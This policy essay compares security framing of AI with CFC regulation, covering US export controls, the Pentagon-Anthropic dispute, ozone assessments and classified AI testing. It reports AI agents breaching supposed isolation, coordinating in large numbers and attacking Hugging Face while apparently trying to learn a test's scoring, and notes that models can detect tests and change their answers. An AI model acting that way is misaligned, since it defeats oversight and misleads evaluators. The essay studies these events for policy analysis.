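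Governments have sometimes given up weapons their armed forces wanted, which is another difficulty for the materialist view. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, suggests anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great powers agreeing to control a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defences by treaty in 1972, and the treaty lasted 30 years. A materialist can reply that the defences worked badly and cost too much, so neither side lost much, and can make the same argument about biological weapons. But if materialists define military value as whatever a government refuses to give up, no case could disprove their view.

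The view that framing follows military value can be tested if military value means what the armed forces asked for before the decision. The view then fits CFCs, where the Pentagon asked for little and the treaty banned nearly all uses, and the atomic bomb. It fits poorly with biological weapons, which the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep as an option. It can't explain why governments have failed to restrain greenhouse gas emissions, which have little value as a weapon, unless economic value counts too.

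American environmental security programmes of the 1990s are further evidence that a security label can mean almost nothing. In 1993 the Pentagon created a Deputy Under Secretary for Environmental Security, whose office mostly cleaned up military bases and helped them obey pollution laws. From 1992 Congress also gave more than $420 million to a military programme of environmental research. Intelligence agencies looked for ways to declassify data they had collected for other purposes so that scientists could use it to study the environment. Security officials had little reason to keep the data secret, because there was no rival to beat or weapon to protect.

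## Emergency powers for AI and environmental statute for CFCs

A security label can change policy by giving officials different laws to use. The United States limited CFCs under environmental and consumer laws that let outsiders sue. For AI, presidents have mostly relied on powers that Congress created for war production, export control, foreign emergencies and military buying. They may have to keep doing so for a while, because Gold found that the Super Intelligence Force was concentrating on existing law, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The case for having security agencies lead on AI depends on whether these powers can produce lasting limits, which critics doubt.

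### How ordinary law limited CFCs

In the United States, the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration used the Toxic Substances Control Act and the food and drug laws to ban CFC propellants in nonessential aerosols such as deodorant and hairspray. They finished the rules in March 1978, about ten months after the EPA's proposal, and exempted some uses, including certain asthma inhalers. The agencies could move quickly partly because manufacturers already had other propellants.

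The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the head of the EPA to propose rules for any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. Manufacturers had argued in a case about leaded petrol that the agency had to prove actual harm before regulating, and Congress chose wording that ruled this out. The EPA could therefore regulate a substance because of predicted harm, without needing to invoke an emergency or identify an enemy.

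But the duty came with no deadline. In 1980 the EPA suggested a limit on all CFC production and then let the idea drop for years. The Natural Resources Defense Council's lawsuit, which put the agency under a deadline, began in 1984 under a section of the Act that lets citizens take the agency to court for neglecting a duty. The parties later pushed the deadline back so that the treaty talks could finish. The EPA then made its rule in the usual way:

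1. In December 1987 it published a proposal and put its evidence in a public file.
2. Companies, environmental groups and anyone else could comment, and the EPA had to answer the significant points.
3. In August 1988 it published the final rule, which gave producers tradeable allowances based on their output in 1986.
4. Opponents had 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to overturn it.

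The agency issued the rule eleven years after the law gave it the duty to regulate, which is a poor record for a statute meant to prevent harm. Still, the statute gave people outside government a way to make a reluctant agency act.

Title VI of the 1990 amendments wrote the phase-out into statute. It set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC production, allowed anyone to petition for a faster schedule and required the EPA to tighten the schedule if the Montreal Protocol became stricter. The EPA later moved the deadline up to the end of 1995. Title VI also has a narrow national security exemption, which covers three halons and one CFC. To grant an exemption, the president must find that no adequate substitute exists and give Congress the reasons within 30 days. Each exemption lasts at most a year.

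Courts could also weaken the regime. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA could not use Title VI to make companies replace HFCs if they had already switched to them. HFCs are substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and Congress gave the EPA separate authority over them in 2020.

### The Defense Production Act reporting rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In his 2023 order, President Biden used the act's lesser-known power to collect information about the industries that defence depends on.

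A company had to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than models of the time had used, or if it had a very large computing cluster. It had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The government could not use the reports to make a company pass a test or stop training.

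In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A company could have challenged a demand for information in court, though none of the large developers did. After the revocation, nobody could bring a lawsuit like the one over CFCs to restore the reports, because no statute required the government to collect them.

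The Act is also fragile. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, yet it lapsed in 1990–91 and again in late 2025. Congress's December 2025 extension ran only to 30 September 2026.

### Export controls on chips and model weights

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a technology abroad if it sees a risk to national security or foreign policy. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the general statute on rulemaking and judicial review, so a challenger usually has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

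US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China have been in place since October 2022. Officials have tightened some and loosened others, but the controls have survived a change of president and party. This is good evidence that security law can produce lasting limits, at least when they target a rival country.

Limits on exporting the models did not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its controls on the export of model weights as the first of their kind. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 the department also withdrew a later draft rule on chips. A former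 official told Reuters reporter Freifeld that this withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the Trump administration over how to lead in AI and protect national security.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict an American company's models. Its letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with more safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

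The reason was a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that exposed its hacking abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives accounts from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Anthropic. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the flaw and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that other public models had similar problems. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that he cited CAISI when members asked who did such evaluations.

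On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

This is the best case so far for people who want security powers to restrain AI. The letter took effect within hours, and the company improved its safeguards before the government relented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group. That company may have wanted to avoid a letter of its own, although it described the limit as short-term.

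The legal basis was much weaker. The department cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The export bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat a mere possibility of access as a release of technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department gave way.

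The method was also a poor fit for the danger. If Fable 5 was unsafe, it was also unsafe when Americans used it, but the letter stopped them only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Rozenshtein points out that limits on foreign staff might also keep out researchers who could fix the problem.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The rules took effect in January 2025, and that December Congress enacted a version of them by ordinary statute.

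According to the Harvard Law Review, this Act would have been an even weaker basis for suspending Fable 5, partly because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from it. In 2020, judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. People who made videos for the app brought one of the successful lawsuits, so people outside the company can sometimes challenge such an order too.

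An emergency under this law expires after a year unless the president renews it, but it can last for decades when both parties agree on who the enemy is. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its Claude models. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but would not allow its models' use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

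On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Lin noticed that the threats were contradictory, since Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

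Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first ever applied to an American company. Hegseth relied on two statutes:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first find that no less intrusive measure is available, and he must notify Congress.
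- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, from 2018, allows similar exclusions but covers risks from "any person".

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, violating its rights to free speech and due process, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, finished one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Two days later Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude on military systems during an operation.

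The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military decisions during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress meant.

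The difference in wording probably helps explain the split, since "person" clearly covers a company that tells its customer what it will not do, while "adversary" hardly does. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

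The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about who should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Congress, rather than a company through its terms of service, should arguably decide whether the armed forces may use AI in autonomous weapons. But this justifies choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, not telling contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic.

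After this dispute, companies have some reason to be careful about what they report to Michael's committee on the Super Intelligence Force.

### Speed, scope, durability and challenge

| Measure | Speed | Scope | Durability | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC aerosol ban, 1978 | About ten months from the EPA's proposal | Nonessential aerosols | Led into stricter controls | Public comment and court review |
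| Title VI, 1990 | Over a year in Congress | All American production, with narrow exemptions | Still in force | Public comment, petitions, citizen suits and court review |
| AI reporting rule, 2023 | First reports due within 90 days | Developers of the largest models | Under 15 months | Mainly companies that had to report |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Two weeks | Exports to China and some other countries | Still in force, with changes | Very limited |
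| Controls on weights, 2025 | Four months' notice | Exports of the strongest closed models | Abandoned before companies had to comply | Very limited |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hours | Foreign users, but in practice everyone | 18 days | Very limited, though a customer sued |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI, 2023 | 17 months | American investors | Replaced by a statute | Public comment, and courts in some cases |
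| Designation under § 3252, 2026 | Four days | Sensitive military systems | Blocked after about three weeks | The company, in a district court |
| Designation under § 4713, 2026 | Four days | Pentagon purchasing | In force in mid-November | The company, in the D.C. Circuit |

The comparison is a little unfair to security law, because Title VI is an act of Congress and most of the AI measures are decisions by presidents and their officials. The EPA's 1980 plan rested on an environmental statute, but it also faded after a new president took office. A limit's durability seems to depend more on whether Congress enacted it, or both parties support it, than on which department is in charge.

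### Whether any of these powers could stop development at home

Congress wrote most of these powers to secure supplies for the armed forces or to deny them to rivals. None includes a test for when a model is too dangerous for an American company to build.

The Defense Production Act may come closest to letting the president stop an AI training run. It lets him allocate materials and facilities to promote national defence, so in theory he could direct scarce chips away from the company doing the training. But the law is meant to get things made, and courts might well object to using it to stop a project. Export controls could disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers, but its American staff could keep working. Emergency economic powers require a foreign interest, and a procurement ban only deprives a company of customers.

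Congress has used security law to stop private development of a technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred companies from owning reactors or the material that fuels them, and since 1954 they have needed a licence. This is strong evidence that security law can impose lasting limits at home, but much weaker evidence that it leads a country to restrain itself, because the government kept the technology for itself and built thousands of bombs.

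So far, the AI record best fits the view that the effect of security framing depends on whether officials fear the technology or a rival. Controls aimed at China have lasted for years, while those that fell on American developers mostly ended quickly. The suspension of Fable 5, the one measure that took a model away from Americans, also fits, since officials were worried about what the model itself could do. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence for the more pessimistic view that security framing works against restraint, because the company's limits provoked the designation.

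The best test of the case for security agencies would be a statute giving one of them a standing power to block an American company's model. If the agency used that power under presidents of both parties, the case would be much stronger. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would not provide that test, because it would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over foreigners who use American technology remotely, while Americans could still use the same models.

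## Open scientific assessment and classified evaluation

Rival governments are more likely to accept a limit if they agree on how serious the danger is. In the 1980s scientists published nearly all their evidence on ozone depletion, so a sceptical government could check it. American agencies now test frontier AI models partly in secret. A Chinese official who hears that a model can help build a weapon may be unable to check the claim. People disagree about whether governments can still negotiate limits when some of the evidence is secret.

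### Who assessed the ozone layer

NASA coordinated the 1985 international assessment, whose sponsors included the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and the European Commission. Cox, Wofsy and colleagues count about 150 contributing scientists from 11 countries in *Introduction and Science Summary*. The scientists drafted their chapters at more than 30 small meetings, and a group of 32 met in Les Diablerets, Switzerland, in July 1985 to review the drafts. Nineteen of the 32 had led chapters and five represented sponsors, which left only eight other reviewers.

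None of the 11 countries was communist. CFC-12 was building up in the atmosphere faster than known emissions could explain, but Cox and colleagues had too little information about the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to say whether the extra gas came from there. Ozone researchers therefore had to deal with secrecy too, but they could measure the air and see that the amount of gas did not match known emissions.

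In October 1986 NASA and four partners set up the Ozone Trends Panel to check two alarming reports from the year before. One described the Antarctic ozone hole, and the other used satellite data to claim a large worldwide loss. More than 100 scientists took part. The panel's members included Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover the danger of CFCs, and Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist. They reanalysed nearly all the original measurements instead of relying on published papers.

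In *Introduction*, Watson, Albritton and colleagues rejected the satellite claim that ozone was declining by about 1% a year, because it depended on unjustified assumptions about how part of the satellite's instruments wore out. Ground stations showed a smaller loss of 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 across much of the Northern Hemisphere, with larger winter losses than models had predicted. The panel also found strong evidence that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Rejecting the most frightening figure probably made the others more believable, and DuPont changed its position soon after the panel announced its results in March 1988.

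The Montreal Protocol made such assessments mandatory. Article 6 requires governments to review their controls at least every four years from 1990 and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The four original panels covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the last two later merged. The figures below come from WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994) and a review of the panels' first decade, Albritton and Kuijpers's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999).

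| Panel | Who took part | Who checked the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Science, 1989 | Scientists from 25 countries, including the Soviet Union and China | 43 scientists at a five-day meeting, and others by post |
| Science, 1994 | 295 scientists, including some from Russia, Cuba and Iran | 123 scientists by post, with anonymous comments, then a meeting of 80 |
| Environmental effects, 1998 | 102 researchers from 31 countries | 70 outside reviewers |
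| Technology and economics, 1998 | 230 experts from 46 countries | Mostly other technical specialists |

According to the Stimson Center, the panels' chairs could choose experts freely, and the experts presented options without recommending a policy or speaking for a government or company. The technology panel recruited people from industry because journals had not yet covered the newest substitutes. Fifteen CFC producers also sponsored a study of possible replacements. WMO published it as a separate volume of the 1989 assessment, so readers could see which research the industry had paid for.

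### How findings led to tighter controls

The 1989 science report let governments compare the effects of different limits on emissions. The atmosphere then held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the Antarctic hole had started to form at 1.5 to 2. WMO calculated that freezing emissions of the main CFCs and halons would let chlorine reach 9.2 parts per billion by 2060, partly because related chemicals would keep increasing. Cutting emissions by half, roughly what the Protocol required, would let it reach 7.2. Ending these emissions and those of the related chemicals by 2000 would bring it down to 1.9.

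The table follows Albritton and Kuijpers, who set the panels' findings beside the decisions that came after them.

| What the panels found | What governments then decided |
|---|---|
| By 1990: CFCs and related chemicals cause the Antarctic hole, and the 1987 limits are too weak to close it | London, 1990: phase out CFCs, and add carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| By 1992: ozone is also falling outside the polar regions, methyl bromide does significant damage, and substitutes could nearly replace CFCs by 1995–1997 | Copenhagen, 1992: bring the deadlines forward, and limit methyl bromide |
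| By 1995–1997: ozone is still falling, and most uses of methyl bromide have alternatives | Vienna, 1995, and Montreal, 1997: phase out methyl bromide faster, and set its schedule for developing countries |

This sequence is good evidence that the assessments mattered, but the findings about danger were not the only influence on governments. Before the Copenhagen meeting, the technology panel had reported that a near-complete phase-out was feasible within a few years, and many multinational companies were already ahead of the treaty's schedule. Learning that a cut was affordable may have persuaded governments as much as learning that it was necessary.

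Governments also acted before the evidence was complete. The International Science Council reports that aircraft were still measuring ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica when diplomats signed the Protocol in 1987. They could accept this uncertainty because the treaty let them adjust the controls as they learned more. Secrecy about AI may therefore do more harm by preventing people from filling gaps in the evidence later than by leaving those gaps now.

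### What the public can read about AI

The closest equivalent to the ozone assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had its first full edition in January 2025. The second, written with more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the text. They draw on published research and do not recommend policies. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to.

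In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel may consider only non-military AI, which excludes much of what worries security officials.

The political scientist Peter Haas would probably be wary of this arrangement. He told GESDA that government-appointed experts tend to offer the advice policymakers want, whereas the ozone scientists already shared values and policy goals. Haas also thinks that Americans who felt the Montreal process had moved too fast helped design the UN's climate panel to be slow, with politicians and diplomats writing its summaries. The AI safety report avoids that problem, but no treaty obliges anyone to act on it, and there is no equivalent of the London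 meeting where governments could respond to a finding that a safeguard has failed.

UK AISI has a security mandate but still publishes a good deal. Since 2024 it has made its testing software, Inspect, freely available so that other researchers can use the same methods. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. The institute withholds the details of its most sensitive chemistry and biology tests. Even so, its example makes it hard to argue that a security mandate rules out open science.

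Companies and outside investigators have also published detailed accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August, alongside reports from OpenAI and another research group, Redwood. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The public usually gets less detail about a failure in a security test, but the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to obtain it.

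### What governments keep to themselves

In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose specialists from across the government help test models for national security risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let officials examine models before release and test them in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

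The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. The American institute has since been renamed CAISI. Its best-known evaluation since then was of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAISI has recently stopped publishing its research. A rival government could reasonably suspect that American testers publicize flaws in foreign models but not in American ones.

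The NSA is even more secretive. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

Evaluations of AI models for nuclear risks are secret partly for legal reasons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. To help Anthropic stop its models from assisting with such weapons, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tested the models and gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a filter built from this list distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests, but outsiders cannot see the classified knowledge behind that figure.

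| Source | What the public can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The full text and its references | Little, since it relies on published work |
| UN scientific panel | Its yearly reports | Military AI is outside its remit |
| UK AISI | Test software, methods and many results | Details of dangerous chemistry and biology |
| Hugging Face incident reports | How the agents behaved and cooperated | Records that OpenAI has not released |
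| CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce | The number of tests and a few results | Most results on American models |
| NSA cyber tests | That the scheme exists | The tests and the list of companies |
| Energy Department nuclear tests | General descriptions and some accuracy figures | The questions and the expert knowledge behind them |

The White House Accord does not require companies to publish what their outside auditors tell their boards, so commercial confidentiality could keep other governments from learning about a problem even if no official had classified it.

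### Why some findings should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for evaluations related to weapons. To show that a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester has to record which steps the model got right, and that record is close to a set of instructions. Ozone scientists didn't have this problem, because research on stratospheric chlorine couldn't be used to make a weapon.

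Biologists have already debated whether to publish potentially dangerous research openly. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave the methods out of their papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. A few months later, it supported publishing revised versions, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. The board's original request was reasonable, but without such a system, it would have kept the findings from people working on vaccines and surveillance.

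Some secrecy also makes tests more accurate. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model will then score well without being more capable in general. Software flaws need to stay secret only until somebody repairs them. These are good reasons to hide questions, working instructions and unrepaired flaws, but weak reasons to hide the overall score, the margin of error or the name of the model.

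### What secrecy costs

In 1985, satellite data appeared to show that the world was losing 1% of its ozone a year. A scientific panel later discovered that a worn instrument part had produced much of that loss. If an intelligence agency had kept the data secret, other governments would still have heard the figure, but the panel could not have found the error. AI tests can also go wrong. A tester may underestimate a model by giving it poor tools, or mistake a lucky guess for skill. Outside scientists are good at finding such errors if they can see how the tester worked.

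Secret evidence about weapons has misled governments before. In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia, where people had reported a "yellow rain". The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues examined samples and found that the spots were full of pollen and closely resembled bee droppings. Most later laboratory tests failed to find the toxins. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. The case damaged trust in accusations about biological weapons while the Soviet Union was secretly developing them.

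Secret findings are also of little use in a public argument. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An agency with a frightening classified result could brief him, but it could not give voters or foreign governments the evidence to judge who was right. Reagan's officials disagreed just as sharply about ozone in 1987, but other governments had read much of the same science and could tell that the Interior Department's doubts were not the scientific consensus.

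### Whether arms control shows a middle course

Rivals have agreed on limits while much of the evidence remained secret. In the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied largely on American figures for both sides' missiles. A Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians present. The talks could succeed because each government had its own satellites and did not need to trust the other's evidence.

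Something similar could work for AI. China has strong AI companies and weapons scientists, so it can test its own models and any American model it can access. If its testers found the same dangers as the Americans, the two governments could agree that a problem exists without sharing classified material. This would be much harder for unreleased models, since nobody abroad can test them.

Nuclear test monitoring combines open and secret evidence more directly. A worldwide network of instruments detects the shock waves from explosions and sends its data to the member states of the test ban treaty, although the treaty has never entered into force. The data show that a test took place and roughly how large it was, but not how to build the bomb. Independent scientists can contribute too. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had sued the EPA over CFCs, worked with the Soviet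 Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

A third method is to have a machine examine the secret information and report only a result. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could measure plutonium in a sealed container and show inspectors only a green or red light. In principle, a computer accepted by all parties could likewise test a secret model with secret questions and report only whether the model exceeded a limit. But no treaty has used the plutonium equipment, partly because each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

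Inspecting AI is harder than inspecting plutonium because some models can recognize a test and change their answers. A developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses, and a test may be out of date within months. A pass or fail result would therefore need much more supporting evidence, including some access to the model's training records.

A more modest approach would need no new equipment. Testers could publish their methods, scores and margins of error while withholding the dangerous details, as UK AISI already largely does. Cleared scientists from outside the agency could then check those details and publish their disagreements. This would help most governments more than it would help the United States or China, because countries without frontier models or weapons laboratories cannot repeat the tests themselves. These countries would be asked to join any wide agreement,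 but at present they would have to take the most serious evidence on trust.

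## DuPont's change of position in 1988 and the AI companies' security arguments

Companies usually know the dangers of what they sell, and they have their own reasons to accept or dispute outside scientists' findings. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the scientific case against the chemicals for years, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The leading AI companies warn the public about their own product, but they can also argue that a hostile country will gain if they slow down. People disagree about whether this gives them a reason, which DuPont lacked, to resist limits.

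### From a pledge to a phase-out

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1975 it promised to stop production if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Meanwhile, it lobbied for a delay of two or three years and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* interprets the pledge as a set of conditions that DuPont presumably never expected to be met. That may be too cynical, because DuPont and other chemical companies also spent $3–5 million on academic research that could have met them.

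DuPont and other American producers lost about 20% of the global market because of the unilateral American aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American factories had spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, so DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

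In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began modelling the effects of growing CFC production. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, but it published a position statement supporting a treaty to limit emissions worldwide because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It also estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

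The final change took about a month in 1988, as Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* and Maxwell and Briscoe recount:

- **22 February:** Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenge DuPont to honour its old pledge.
- **4 March:** DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeats the pledge but replies that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".
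- **15 March:** The Ozone Trends Panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, publishes its findings.
- **24 March:** DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs completely.

DuPont gave no date for ending CFC production. Its CFC sales were $600 million a year, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers." The company was giving up about 2% of its total revenue, which was then roughly $30 billion.

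DuPont's support for a fast phase-out was inconsistent after 1988. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. By 1991 DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to move faster.

### Why DuPont moved

DuPont attributed its decision to the science. One of its officials, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The announcement came nine days after the panel's report, which supports his account. But Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had in effect chosen its course in 1986 and only sped it up in 1988. They add that DuPont's officials expected the panel's findings to bring faster regulation, and that its head of external affairs warned that competitors might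 announce their own withdrawal first. The science therefore explains when DuPont made the announcement better than it explains why the company was already moving in that direction.

The senators' letter may have helped too. DuPont denied that it had, but when its officials visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had started the letter.

DuPont shifted its position in 1986 largely for financial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies could make the new chemicals, so it would face less competition. Customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

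DuPont did not have a replacement ready when it supported a ban, though this is sometimes given as its reason. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that DuPont's main candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests. Another promising chemical, a solvent for electronics, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Allied-Signal, an American competitor, and several Japanese companies were also developing substitutes. Profits were less secure than DuPont had hoped, because electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

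Fear of lawsuits is the explanation with the least support. A person with skin cancer could hardly prove that one company's CFCs had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list liability among the motives. DuPont's lawyers may still have disliked selling a product that the company's own scientists now considered dangerous, but that is a guess.

The best explanation for why DuPont wanted a treaty is that it would also bind its competitors. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless companies acted. The EPA wanted a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30, so a treaty full of compromises looked better to DuPont than a domestic rule. The treaty would also cover the European companies that had profited from the aerosol ban, and DuPont made its support conditional on assurances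 that it would not favour them. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes.

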